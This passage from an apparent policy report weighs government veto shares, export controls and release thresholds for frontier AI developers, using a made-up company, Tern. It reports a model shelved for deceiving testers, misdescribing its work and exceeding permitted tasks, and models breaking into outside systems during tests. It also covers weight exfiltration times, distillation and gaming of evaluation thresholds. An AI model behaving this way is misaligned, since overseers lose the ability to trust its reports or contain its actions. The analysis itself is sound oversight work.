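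The shift is even more explicit in a Delaware rule, quoted by Finley, for close corporations, which are small private companies that have few shareholders and elect a special legal status. If their shareholders agree to restrict the board's discretion, the agreement moves liability for managerial acts from the directors to those shareholders. UK law applies a similar idea more widely. A person whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow can count as a "shadow director" and owe duties to the company, even without a seat on the board.

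For a government, political responsibility may matter more than legal responsibility. Suppose a regional government approves Alder Furniture's safety budget every year and chooses the manager who spends it. A fire then destroys the sawmill, and the government's inspectors conclude that the budget was too small. If the government fines Alder, Alder can reply that the government approved the budget and picked the manager. If the government had only sent in a monitor, it would have known about the worn blades and the missing staff, but Alder would have made the decisions and would be much easier to hold to account for the fire.

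## Weight transfer: when ownership changes and when only a copy moves

Among a frontier developer's decisions, handing over a model's weights is the most like the asset sales that veto shares already cover. Rolls-Royce needs the British government's consent to sell a material part of its submarine reactor business, and a charter could protect a model in much the same way. But unlike a company that sells a business, a developer can give away its weights and still have them, and it can lose control of them without selling anything.

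### Seven routes out of the company

Tern is a made-up Delaware developer with one frontier model. A government holds its veto share, which covers mergers and the sale of any subsidiary or most of the company's assets. The table lists the ways somebody else could get Tern's weights, or the ability to make similar ones.

| Route | What the other side gets | Is there a corporate act that a clause can name? |
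|---|---|---|
| Sale of the company | The weights, the staff and everything else | Yes, a merger or a transfer of shares |
| Sale of a subsidiary | Whatever weights the subsidiary owns | Yes, a contract of sale |
| Exclusive license | The sole right to use the weights, usually with a copy | Yes, a license agreement |
| Hosting on a partner's or foreign servers | A copy on machines that the host controls | Partly: the hosting contract, but not each later copy |
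| Publication as open weights | A copy for anyone who downloads it | Yes, if the charter makes publication a formal decision |
| Theft | A copy | No |
| Hiring away the team | The knowledge needed to train a similar model | No, unless a license comes with it |

Tern's veto covers the sale of the company or a subsidiary. It may not cover an exclusive license, because Tern would still own the weights even though only the licensee could use them. A court might have to decide whether such a license amounts to selling most of the company's assets.

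Hosting is hard to control with a veto for a different reason. If Tern rents machines from a cloud company, a veto clause can name the rental contract. But once that contract is in force, Tern's engineers may copy the weights to new machines every week, and their software may do it automatically whenever a machine fails. Publishing the weights is a deliberate choice, but an engineer can do it by uploading a file, without a contract or a shareholder vote. A veto also doesn't stop someone from stealing the weights or a researcher from resigning to join a competitor.

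### Thirteen minutes

Suppose Tern's model has one trillion parameters and uses 8 bits, or one byte, to store each of them. The weights then take up $10^{12}$ bytes, which is one terabyte. A 10-gigabit link carries $10^{10}$ bits per second, so the time needed to copy the whole model is

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{10}\ \text{bits per second}} = 800\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 13 minutes. A real transfer would take a little longer, because no link runs at its full speed all the time. With 4 bits per parameter, the model would be half the size and the copy would take half as long.

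| Speed of the link | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds |

The Portuguese government had about seven weeks to consider the sale of Vivo, and U.S. Steel announced its plan for Granite City about two months ahead. A holder who first hears of a weight transfer when the copying starts has 13 minutes to respond. The short notice matters most for theft and for copies that Tern's own staff make in the course of their work. It matters less when the copy follows a contract, because two companies may negotiate a license for weeks and a charter can require notice before they sign it.

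Tern could also protect its weights by limiting the traffic leaving the machines that hold them to 100 megabits per second, which would give its security team most of a day to notice a large transfer and cut the connection. But the limit would slow Tern's own deliveries to its data centers, and it wouldn't stop someone with access to the building from leaving with a disk.

U.S. Steel could have restarted Granite City after a late objection, but a late objection can do little once a copy of the weights has left the company. If Tern sends its weights to another company and the government then objects, Tern can ask that company to delete them, but the government can't easily check whether it kept a second copy. A charter can declare an unauthorized license "null and void", as U.S. Steel's does for the acts on its list. That could help against an American company that has assets to lose and would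 obey a court, but it would be almost useless against a foreign intelligence service or thousands of people who had downloaded the file.

If the government does refuse in time, the weights stay where they are, which is usually what the holder wants, and nobody has to invest in or repair anything to keep them there. But the benefit may shrink as others catch up. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that in July 2026, evaluators at NIST, the US standards agency, judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with open weights, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. In May they had put another Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier. If these gaps are typical, a refusal that keeps a model's weights from a Chinese competitor protects a lead of only months. That could still matter a great deal if others use those months to prepare for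 a dangerous capability.

### Buying the technology and the staff but not the company

A company can often get a developer's technology without buying the developer. It pays for a license, usually nonexclusive, and hires the founders and the most valuable researchers. The developer keeps its name, its shareholders and its legal independence. Microsoft's deal with the startup Inflection AI in 2024 was an early example. National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust* lists similar deals by Amazon, Google and Meta. In 2025, for instance, Google reportedly agreed to pay $2.4 billion for a license from Windsurf, which makes AI coding tools, and hired its chief executive and several researchers without taking a stake in the company.

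The chipmaker Nvidia made a deal of this kind in December 2025 with Groq, a startup that designs chips for running AI models. Groq gave Nvidia a nonexclusive license to its technology, and Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff joined Nvidia. Groq said it would remain independent under a new chief executive and keep its cloud service running, according to the statement reproduced in Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal*. The price is uncertain. CNBC reported that Nvidia was acquiring Groq for $20 billion in cash, but neither company commented on that report, according to DealStreetAsia's *Nvidia seals tech licensing deal with AI startup Groq, hires key execs*. An Nvidia spokesperson said "We haven't acquired Groq", according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software*.

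In August 2026, Nvidia made a similar deal with Poolside, a startup that builds AI models for programming. Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license Poolside's model-building software and offered jobs to 109 Poolside employees. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*, reports that a letter about the deal stated that it was not an acquisition. Nvidia also invested $1 billion in Poolside, which was valued at $12 billion before the investment. Poolside's existing investors will be paid from Nvidia's funds, much as they would be after a sale, but the company will stay independent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Strikes $7B Licensing And Investment Deal With AI Startup Poolside*.

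If a government had held a veto share like Tern's in both startups, it would probably have had nothing to refuse at Groq. Nobody merged with the company or bought a subsidiary, Groq kept its technology, and its staff were free to resign. At Poolside, the license and the job offers would also have fallen outside the veto. The $1 billion investment would have given Nvidia about 7.7% of the company if all of it went into new shares, well below the 15% limit on foreign holders at BAE Systems. A broader clause covering any issue of new shares would have let the government block the investment, but Nvidia could then have dropped the investment and gone ahead with the license and the hiring.

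The government could have argued that the license and the hiring together amounted to a sale of the company's main assets. Antitrust lawyers are having almost the same argument about the Clayton Act, the main American merger law, which covers purchases of a company's shares or assets. David Wong argues in a *Yale Law Journal* comment, described in *National Law Review*, that a startup's staff may count as an asset. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has said the agency is examining whether companies should have reported some of these deals as acquisitions, according to Mondaq's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions In Tech Industry*. He also said the FTC couldn't write a single rule for all of them.

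The FTC can investigate a deal that nobody reported, but a veto holder can rely only on the wording of the charter. If the charter gives a veto over a "sale of assets", a nonexclusive license and 109 resignations do not fit that term well.

These deals show that a buyer can obtain much of what makes a developer valuable while leaving its ownership almost unchanged. They aren't examples of frontier weights being transferred, since Groq designs chips and Nvidia licensed Poolside's tools for building models. Companies may also choose this structure because it is quicker than a merger, rather than to avoid needing anyone's consent.

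### A clause that covers copies

To control the other routes, Tern's charter would have to name them. A clause could read as follows:

> Without the prior written consent of the holder of the veto share, neither the Company nor any subsidiary may (a) sell Covered Weights, or a subsidiary that holds them; (b) license Covered Weights to anyone, exclusively or not, if the licensee will hold a copy; (c) place Covered Weights on machines at any site not on the Site List; (d) publish Covered Weights; or (e) license its training software to a person who hires more than 10% of the Company's research staff in the 12 months before or after the license. "Covered Weights" means all or part of the weights of any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and of any model that the Company makes by modifying such a model. The holder keeps the Site List, and a site leaves it if control of the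 site's operator changes. The Company must give the holder 20 business days' notice of an act under (a), (b), (d) or (e), and five business days' notice of a new site. If the holder does not answer in time, the Company may use the new site but may not do any of the other acts.

The threshold of $10^{26}$ operations comes from an American export rule of January 2025. That rule also counted later training, such as fine-tuning, toward the total, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. A threshold in operations is easy to check, but it's only a rough measure of what a model can do. If Tern found a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing, the new model could fall outside the clause. The charter could let the holder lower the threshold, but investors would then have to accept a restriction that might grow after they bought their shares.

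Paragraph (e) is meant for deals like Poolside's. If the 109 people were more than a tenth of the research staff and accepted their offers, Poolside would have needed consent for the license. Employees could still resign, but without the license, hiring a large group of them would be less useful to the new employer, which would have to rebuild the software from memory and risk a lawsuit over trade secrets.

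### What still gets through

A buyer could get around paragraph (e) by hiring 9% of the researchers now and another 9% in 13 months. It could also hire half of them and do without the license. The clause doesn't prevent that, and a stricter one would soon interfere with the staff's freedom to change jobs.

Tern's clause also doesn't cover distillation, in which a customer sends the model a very large number of questions and trains a new model on the answers, because none of the original weights leave the developer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often warned of foreign laboratories, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, extracting its models' abilities this way. To cover distillation, the holder would need a say in who can use the model and how much, which is a decision about release.

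The weights may also stay in place while the company hosting them changes owners. Suppose Tern's model runs in a data center in Norway, and a foreign company buys the operator. Nobody has copied the weights, and Tern has made no decision. The clause takes the site off the list, but Tern then has to move its model out, and the old operator may still have a copy on its disks. The holder would also need to know that the operator had a new owner. American officials faced a similar problem when they wrote new rules on renting out computing power in November 2026. Under those rules, chip sellers are expected to find out who owns a data center's customers, so that companies can't avoid the rules "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", as quoted in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*.

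No consent clause can cover theft. Tern's charter could require the company to keep its weights secure, but that would be a standard of conduct, like the safe maintenance of Alder's saws. The clause's other paragraphs also depend partly on conduct. The charter binds the company, but an engineer with access may copy the weights to an unlisted site without knowing that the clause exists. Tern's board would have to enforce the Site List with software that blocks transfers to any other site. Tern would also need a register of copies, much like BAE Systems' register of foreign-held shares.

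### What the clause would do to ordinary business

A simpler clause would require consent for every copy that leaves Tern's own machines. If Tern served its customers from 12 rented data centers and updated its model twice a month, it would have to ask for consent 288 times a year, more than once every working day. The government would probably approve most requests without reading them, as Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal does, so important requests could go through along with the routine ones.

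With the Site List, Tern asks for consent only when it wants to use a new data center. If it adds four a year, it sends four requests, and the holder has time to look into who owns each site and who can enter it. Updates and repairs at existing sites need no consent. But the holder no longer knows how many copies exist at a listed site or what the operator's staff do with them.

Paragraph (b) would still hinder some legitimate business. A bank or a hospital might want to run the model on its own machines so that its data never leaves the building. Each such contract would have to go to the government first, which could take up to 20 business days, while a competitor without a veto share could sign immediately. If Tern expected 50 such customers, it could ask the holder to approve a standard contract in advance, perhaps one that keeps the weights in encrypted hardware.

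The rules on silence also affect whether the holder will use the veto. A minister who would rather not decide about publication can leave the request unanswered, and the weights stay private. This protects against an irreversible mistake, but it also lets the government block publication without giving reasons. Because publication is also a product launch, the delay could be expensive. For a new data center, the holder has to object within a week, which many governments would find hard unless they had staff who already knew the operators.

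### Export controls on weights after November 2026

An export control applies to anyone who sends a controlled item abroad, whatever the company's charter says. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) established one for model weights. It required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country, and officials would normally have refused licenses for countries outside a short list of allies. The rule also covered weights made abroad with American chips. It excluded published weights.

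This control hardly had a chance to work. According to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025), companies had to comply with most of the rule from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. It stopped enforcing the rule but left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a new rule removed the control on weights when it took effect on November 19, 2026. The new rule covers chips and rented computing power and adds no new control on weights.

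The Commerce Department can still act against a single company by letter. On June 12, 2026, it told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that a second letter on June 26 exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos 5. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with additional safeguards.

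Such a letter has an advantage over a veto because the government doesn't have to wait for the company to propose something. The government can also issue one quickly. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the letter and that none had to. But the government still has to know when to act. According to press reports, the June letter followed a warning from another American company, which told officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. If nobody warns the government about a weight transfer, its letter may arrive after the copy has been sent.

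The letter's legal basis is doubtful, though a letter about weights would probably have a stronger one. *Harvard Law Review* points out that someone who sends questions to Fable never sees its weights or source code, so calling this an export of technology is a stretch. Handing over the weights would probably be an export. The letter also relied partly on a provision about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, which would better justify stopping a transfer to a Chinese company than one to a Canadian bank. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the letter.

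Export rules exempt software that is already widely available, so a developer that publishes its weights may put them beyond export control. Tern's clause would cover both publication and a license to an American competitor, which isn't an export unless foreign nationals on the competitor's staff get access to the weights. The advantage of export controls is that they apply to developers whose investors would never accept a veto share.

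### Controlling the chips instead

The US government also tries to control weights indirectly, through the chips that train and run them, which customs officers can see. Since January 2026, companies have had to meet a list of conditions to export certain advanced Nvidia chips to China. One condition is that cloud companies receiving the chips promise not to transfer weights trained on them, according to *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*.

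The November rule goes further on rented computing. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if they know the center provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed the limit. The limit makes it harder to train a frontier model on rented machines, but running a copy takes far fewer chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 can hold Tern's one-terabyte model. Even with some extra memory for the calculations, a Chinese company could run a stolen copy on rented machines and stay far below the limit.

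The rule also doesn't cover data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. It may face a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had supported a bill to give it power over remote access to chips. Congress never passed the bill, and the department issued the rule anyway.

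### Foreign buyers and thieves

Foreign-investment review requires a foreign investor. If a Japanese company wanted to buy Tern, CFIUS could demand a security agreement and a monitor. But it would have had no obvious role in Groq's deal with Nvidia, because both companies are American. A foreign company that took a license from Tern without buying shares would probably fall outside the review too. Tern's clause would cover that license regardless of who the licensee was.

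Of these powers, only a security duty is aimed directly at theft. It could require Tern to limit who can copy the weights, record every copy and slow down the links out of its data centers. The 2025 export rule would have made such protections a condition of storing the most advanced weights abroad, but the government withdrew the rule. Tern could write the same duties into its charter. The government would then need a separate right to inspect the machines and the record of copies.

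## Release: an event that repeats and comes in stages

Tern's clause on weights doesn't stop a stranger from using the model over the internet. A government worried about what such users might do needs a say in release, which means any step that makes a model available outside the developer. A company releases a model deliberately, so release looks much easier to veto than the upkeep of a sawmill. But the same model may be released several times, and its safeguards keep changing afterwards.

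### Which step needs consent?

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 looked a lot like a corporate event. The company chose a date, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the launch with the commerce secretary two days beforehand. Officials could ask for a delay before the public had access. A charter could require a holder's consent for such a launch.

The drafter would have to decide which stage of a release needs consent. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), outside testers first tried to break the safeguards, then a small group of partners got a preview, and the public had to wait. If the clause covers only the public launch, the company can serve large customers without the veto holder's consent. If it also covers testers' access, the holder has to decide before seeing the test results.

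It can also be unclear whether consent to a release covers the underlying model or only one version of it. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the general public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, and a few partners working on cyber defense got Mythos 5, which has fewer. If consent covers the underlying model, a holder who approves Fable 5 has also approved Mythos 5. If it covers only one version, the company may need consent whenever it changes a safeguard.

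Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. When Anthropic brought the model back on July 1, it introduced a new classifier that blocked a known trick for getting around the safeguards, but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifiers, which makes this an ongoing activity.

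### Seven models in 16 weeks

Anthropic made five launch announcements between June and September 2026. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on June 9. Test scores for Opus 5 are dated July 24 (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on September 1 (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*, 2026), and Opus 5.5 on September 22 (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Sonnet 5.5 was out by September 29 (ASCII.jp, *Anthropic announces 'Claude Sonnet 5.5'*, 2026).

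Suppose a government had received a veto over these launches on June 2. It gets each model up to 30 days before launch, and its only team works on one announcement at a time.

| Announcement | Date | Days since the previous launch | Review days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9 | Not counted | 7 |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | 45 | 30 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | 39 | 30 |
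| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | 21 | 21 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | By September 29 | At most 7 | At most 7 |

If the team had insisted on 30 days for every announcement, Sonnet 5.5 would have been delayed until about October 31. The government could hire more teams instead, but it would have needed three around September 1, when the review periods for the last three announcements overlapped.

Five requests in 16 weeks is manageable. But the announcements covered seven models, and if each had needed separate consent for testers, selected customers and the public, the holder would have faced 21 requests. If the clause also covered changes to safeguards, and Anthropic adjusted the safeguards of all seven models every two weeks, it would have to ask for consent to those changes 182 times a year. The holder would probably approve most of those requests with little scrutiny, so a clause limited to the first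 launch to customers and the first to the public seems more practical.

### Four releases that somebody held back

Developers or officials held back at least four releases between June and September 2026. None of these steps relied on a share.

| Model | What happened | Who decided | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Off the market from June 12 to July 1 | The Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access; Anthropic then switched the model off for everyone | A binding letter under export law, on a disputed basis |
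| GPT-5.6 | Only selected partners until July 9 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | No known binding order |
| GPT-6 Astra | Restricted roll-out from September 3 | OpenAI | Company policy |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No release in October | OpenAI | Company policy |

Fable 5 had been available for three days when the Commerce Department imposed restrictions on it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. News Times (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the department's letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions. Jeffrey Kessler, the export control official, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reports. He said such assessments were the job of the department's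 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its older Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted Fable 5 back on the market. But if the result is right, the Amazon report was weak evidence for withdrawing Fable 5, because an attacker could have got the same help from other models.

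The letter cited both the rule on military intelligence and a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Mayer Brown adds to the doubts about the letter's legal basis by citing three opinions that the department issued between 2009 and 2014. In those opinions, which companies still rely on, the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some lawmakers think it doesn't have that power yet.

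The government got promises from Anthropic in return for lifting the restrictions. It wrote in a June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that Anthropic had committed to work with it on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic also promised officials early access to important new models, staff to work beside the government's testers, and computing power for the tests. As at Britoil, a government exchanged permission for promises about conduct, although some of Anthropic's promises continued work it was already doing.

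### A request that was hard to refuse

Before GPT-5.6 launched, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model to government-approved partners because it had "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that around 20 organizations were approved. OpenAI agreed, but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept good tools from users and cyber defenders.

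CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told reporters that OpenAI had been cleared to launch, and the public launch followed two days later. A White House official denied any approval, saying "No such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

On paper, government review before release is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2 invites developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. It also states that it doesn't authorize a mandatory license, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains. An earlier draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review, according to The Next Web, but Trump rejected it in May.

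OpenAI had good reason to see the request as more than a suggestion. The order's disclaimer limits only the order and leaves the export laws unchanged. Fable 5 was off the market under those laws when the request came. According to Tom's Hardware, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 without the agencies' approval. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary path. As at Granite City, a threat seems to have been enough without a formal refusal.

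### Two decisions by OpenAI

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra without any known government order. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability, where OpenAI's own risk policy requires special caution. The roll-out began on September 3 with a limited set of organizations, and wider access was to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities. A veto holder who could only accept or refuse the whole launch could not have imposed these limits directly, but could have made them a condition of its consent.

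OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes inaccurately described what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

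In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for such decisions. The case shows that a developer can decide not to release its own product without an outsider's veto. It doesn't show what OpenAI would do if the results were just as bad and a competitor was about to launch a better model. The nonprofit's safety committee could also have stopped the launch, but OpenAI presented the decision as the company's own.

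### What a holder needs in order to refuse well

A minister who receives only a developer's summary of its own tests can veto a release, but has little basis for deciding whether to. To judge a release, the holder would need the detailed test results and access to the model with and without its safeguards. It would also need people who can run their own tests and compare the model with those already on the market. Without that comparison, a holder reading the Amazon report might have refused Fable 5 for something that much weaker models could also do.

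Models that act on their own are harder to test, because a correct result can hide a serious mistake along the way. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the booking may conclude that all went well. The tester has to read the record of every step to find out what else the agent did.

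The American government has few people for this work. According to the same article, CAISI, now called CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of A100 chip time on automated attempts to break GPT-5.6's safeguards. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, this one kind of test on one family of models cost about $1.05 million, more than a tenth of CAISSI's yearly budget.

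The company could pay for the computing, as Anthropic has offered to do. The holder would still need its own experts to choose the tests, or it would mostly be checking what the company wanted checked.

A holder also needs a deadline it can meet. The executive order doesn't set one for the government's answer, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A charter should set one. But if silence counted as consent once the deadline passed, as it does for new data centers in Tern's clause on weights, an understaffed holder would lose its veto when several models arrived together.

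### What stays in place after a refusal

If the holder refuses a launch, the public keeps using the older models. This is a good default if the danger comes from customers, such as criminals who would use the new model to break into computers.

A veto over release leaves the developer with the new model, and its staff can keep running it. Shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra didn't by itself stop OpenAI from using it internally, although the company had separately paused some work on its newest models. Several of the year's worst known incidents also happened before the models involved reached customers or outside customer use. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models from Google, Meta and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during tests. A release veto would not have prevented these break-ins, because the developers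 or their contractors were running the models. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic went a little further than a release veto, since it also restricted the company's own foreign employees.

A veto is just as little use against a model already on the market. If a holder had approved Fable 5 on June 9 and read the Amazon report three days later, it would have been too late to refuse the release. A charter could solve this by making each consent expire after 90 days, or as soon as someone finds a serious way around the safeguards. The company would then need new consent to keep selling the model. Seven models would require about 28 renewals a year, and customers might hesitate to build products on a model that could be withdrawn at short notice.

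### A threshold for consent

Supporters of a release veto can reply that the holder doesn't need to see every model, because the charter could require consent only above a threshold of dangerous capability. If the Fable and Mythos models had been the only ones to cross that threshold in the summer of 2026, the holder would have had two announcements to review, 84 days apart, and one team could have spent a month on each.

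For Tern, the made-up developer, a clause of this kind might read:

> The Company may not give customers access to a model without the holder's consent if the model, with its safeguards switched off and without human help, produces a complete working attack on an up-to-date web browser in at least one of 100 attempts.

The four models that somebody held back give a rough test of this threshold.

| Model | Would it have crossed the threshold? | What the holder could have done |
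|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably not | Nothing |
| Fable 5 | Probably, because it shares its underlying model with Mythos 5 | Judged whether the safeguards were strong enough |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably, given OpenAI's "Critical" rating | Refused, or set limits on access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably, if it was at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | Refused, but perhaps without seeing the main problem |

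GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example of a model the threshold would have missed. In OpenAI's tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and built parts of an attack but never a complete one. The holder would therefore have had no say over its release, even though the White House was worried enough to ask for a delay. A threshold that counted partial attacks would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would also have covered more models that pose little danger, and the holder would again have had to review most launches.

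A browser test measures skill at hacking, but with GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI was worried about deception and about the model exceeding its instructions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed mandatory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A charter could set a threshold for each, but defining "loss of control" as a number is much harder than counting successful attacks on a browser.

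Even counting attacks is less simple than it looks. If a model succeeds in any single attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 33% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, 87% in 100 and 98% in 200. A company that could choose the number of attempts could therefore often keep such a model below the threshold by allowing only a few. The clause would also have to fix how much computing each attempt may use, because OpenAI found that the GPT-5.6 models got better at cyber tasks when they had more time to reason.

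Should the threshold be public? The government's threshold under the executive order is classified, and the rules of its review were still secret in September, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Delaware law would let a charter refer to a threshold that an outside body sets, but investors could hardly judge the risk of a veto if they weren't allowed to know when it applied. The European court's demand for precise criteria that investors can know in advance also favors a public threshold. But a developer that knows the exact test can train its model to do badly on it.

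OpenAI acknowledged that a benchmark threshold can't cover all the uses people may find for a model, or all the tools they may connect it to. This is a good reason not to use a threshold to judge whether a release is safe. The holder can still use one to choose which releases need a closer look, and a fairly low threshold is better for that purpose, as long as the holder has enough staff for the additional reviews.

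### If the government owned part of the developer

In early July 2026, days after OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, news came out that the company had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might have needed an act of Congress, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion.

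Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* points out that a stake would give the government a vested interest in whether to limit a model's release. If a delay lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the government would lose about $426 million on paper. It could also gain by delaying a competitor's model. Altman proposed that every leading American developer give up the same share, which would reduce the temptation to favor one of them. But the government would then profit from faster releases across the industry.

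A veto share without a dividend avoids this conflict, since its value to the government doesn't rise with the company's profits. But the government still isn't neutral, because it collects taxes from AI companies, wants them to stay ahead of China's, and may want to please or punish particular executives.

Officials can also have interests of their own. In November 2026, House Democrats opened an investigation into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The investigation arose from the department's handling of chip exports, not from its decisions on models, and had produced no findings. But Lutnick had also signed the letter on Fable 5 and discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman. The steward-owned companies deal with this problem by forbidding the people who make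 the foundation's decisions to profit from what it does. A government could apply the same rule to the officials who decide on releases, and could keep any shares it owns in a separate fund that has no say in those decisions.

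## Training and internal use: conduct without a moment of consent

A veto over release does not cover the months in which a developer's staff train a model, test it and work with it. A government worried about those months needs a say in training and in internal use (running the model within the company), but staff do most of this work without asking anyone's permission.

### Five stages and the decisions in them

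Tern, the made-up developer, makes a model in five stages that partly overlap. Its staff collect and filter text and computer code. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of that text as software adjusts its weights a little after every batch. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Meanwhile, the staff evaluate saved copies of the model and use the better ones as agents that write code and run experiments, often for the next model.

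| Stage | Decision that a clause could name | Work that goes on without one |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Buying a large collection of text | Filtering, mixing and replacing text |
| Pre-training | Starting a run above a set size | Weight updates, and restarts after faults |
| Reinforcement learning | Starting a run, or taking it past a set point | New tasks and changes to the graders |
| Evaluation | Starting a test with safeguards switched off | Repeating the test on each new copy |
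| Internal use | Opening a model to more of the staff | Every task that the staff give it |

Many choices that shape a model's behavior belong in the last column. For example, if a grader gives full marks to programs that only appear to work, the model will learn to write such programs. An engineer can introduce a grader like that at any time.

Real developers require some formal approvals. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next one. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also added a mandatory test of the model's behavior before more employees could use it. Other checks produce information without requiring anyone's consent. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that developers' policies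 typically schedule evaluations during training and both before and after deployment.

### A limit of 10^26 operations

The obvious clause for Tern's charter would require the holder's consent for any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing. A very large run needs thousands of chips and a large budget, so somebody has to decide to start it, and the company can count the operations. Suppose the limit is $10^{26}$ operations, as in Tern's clause on weights.

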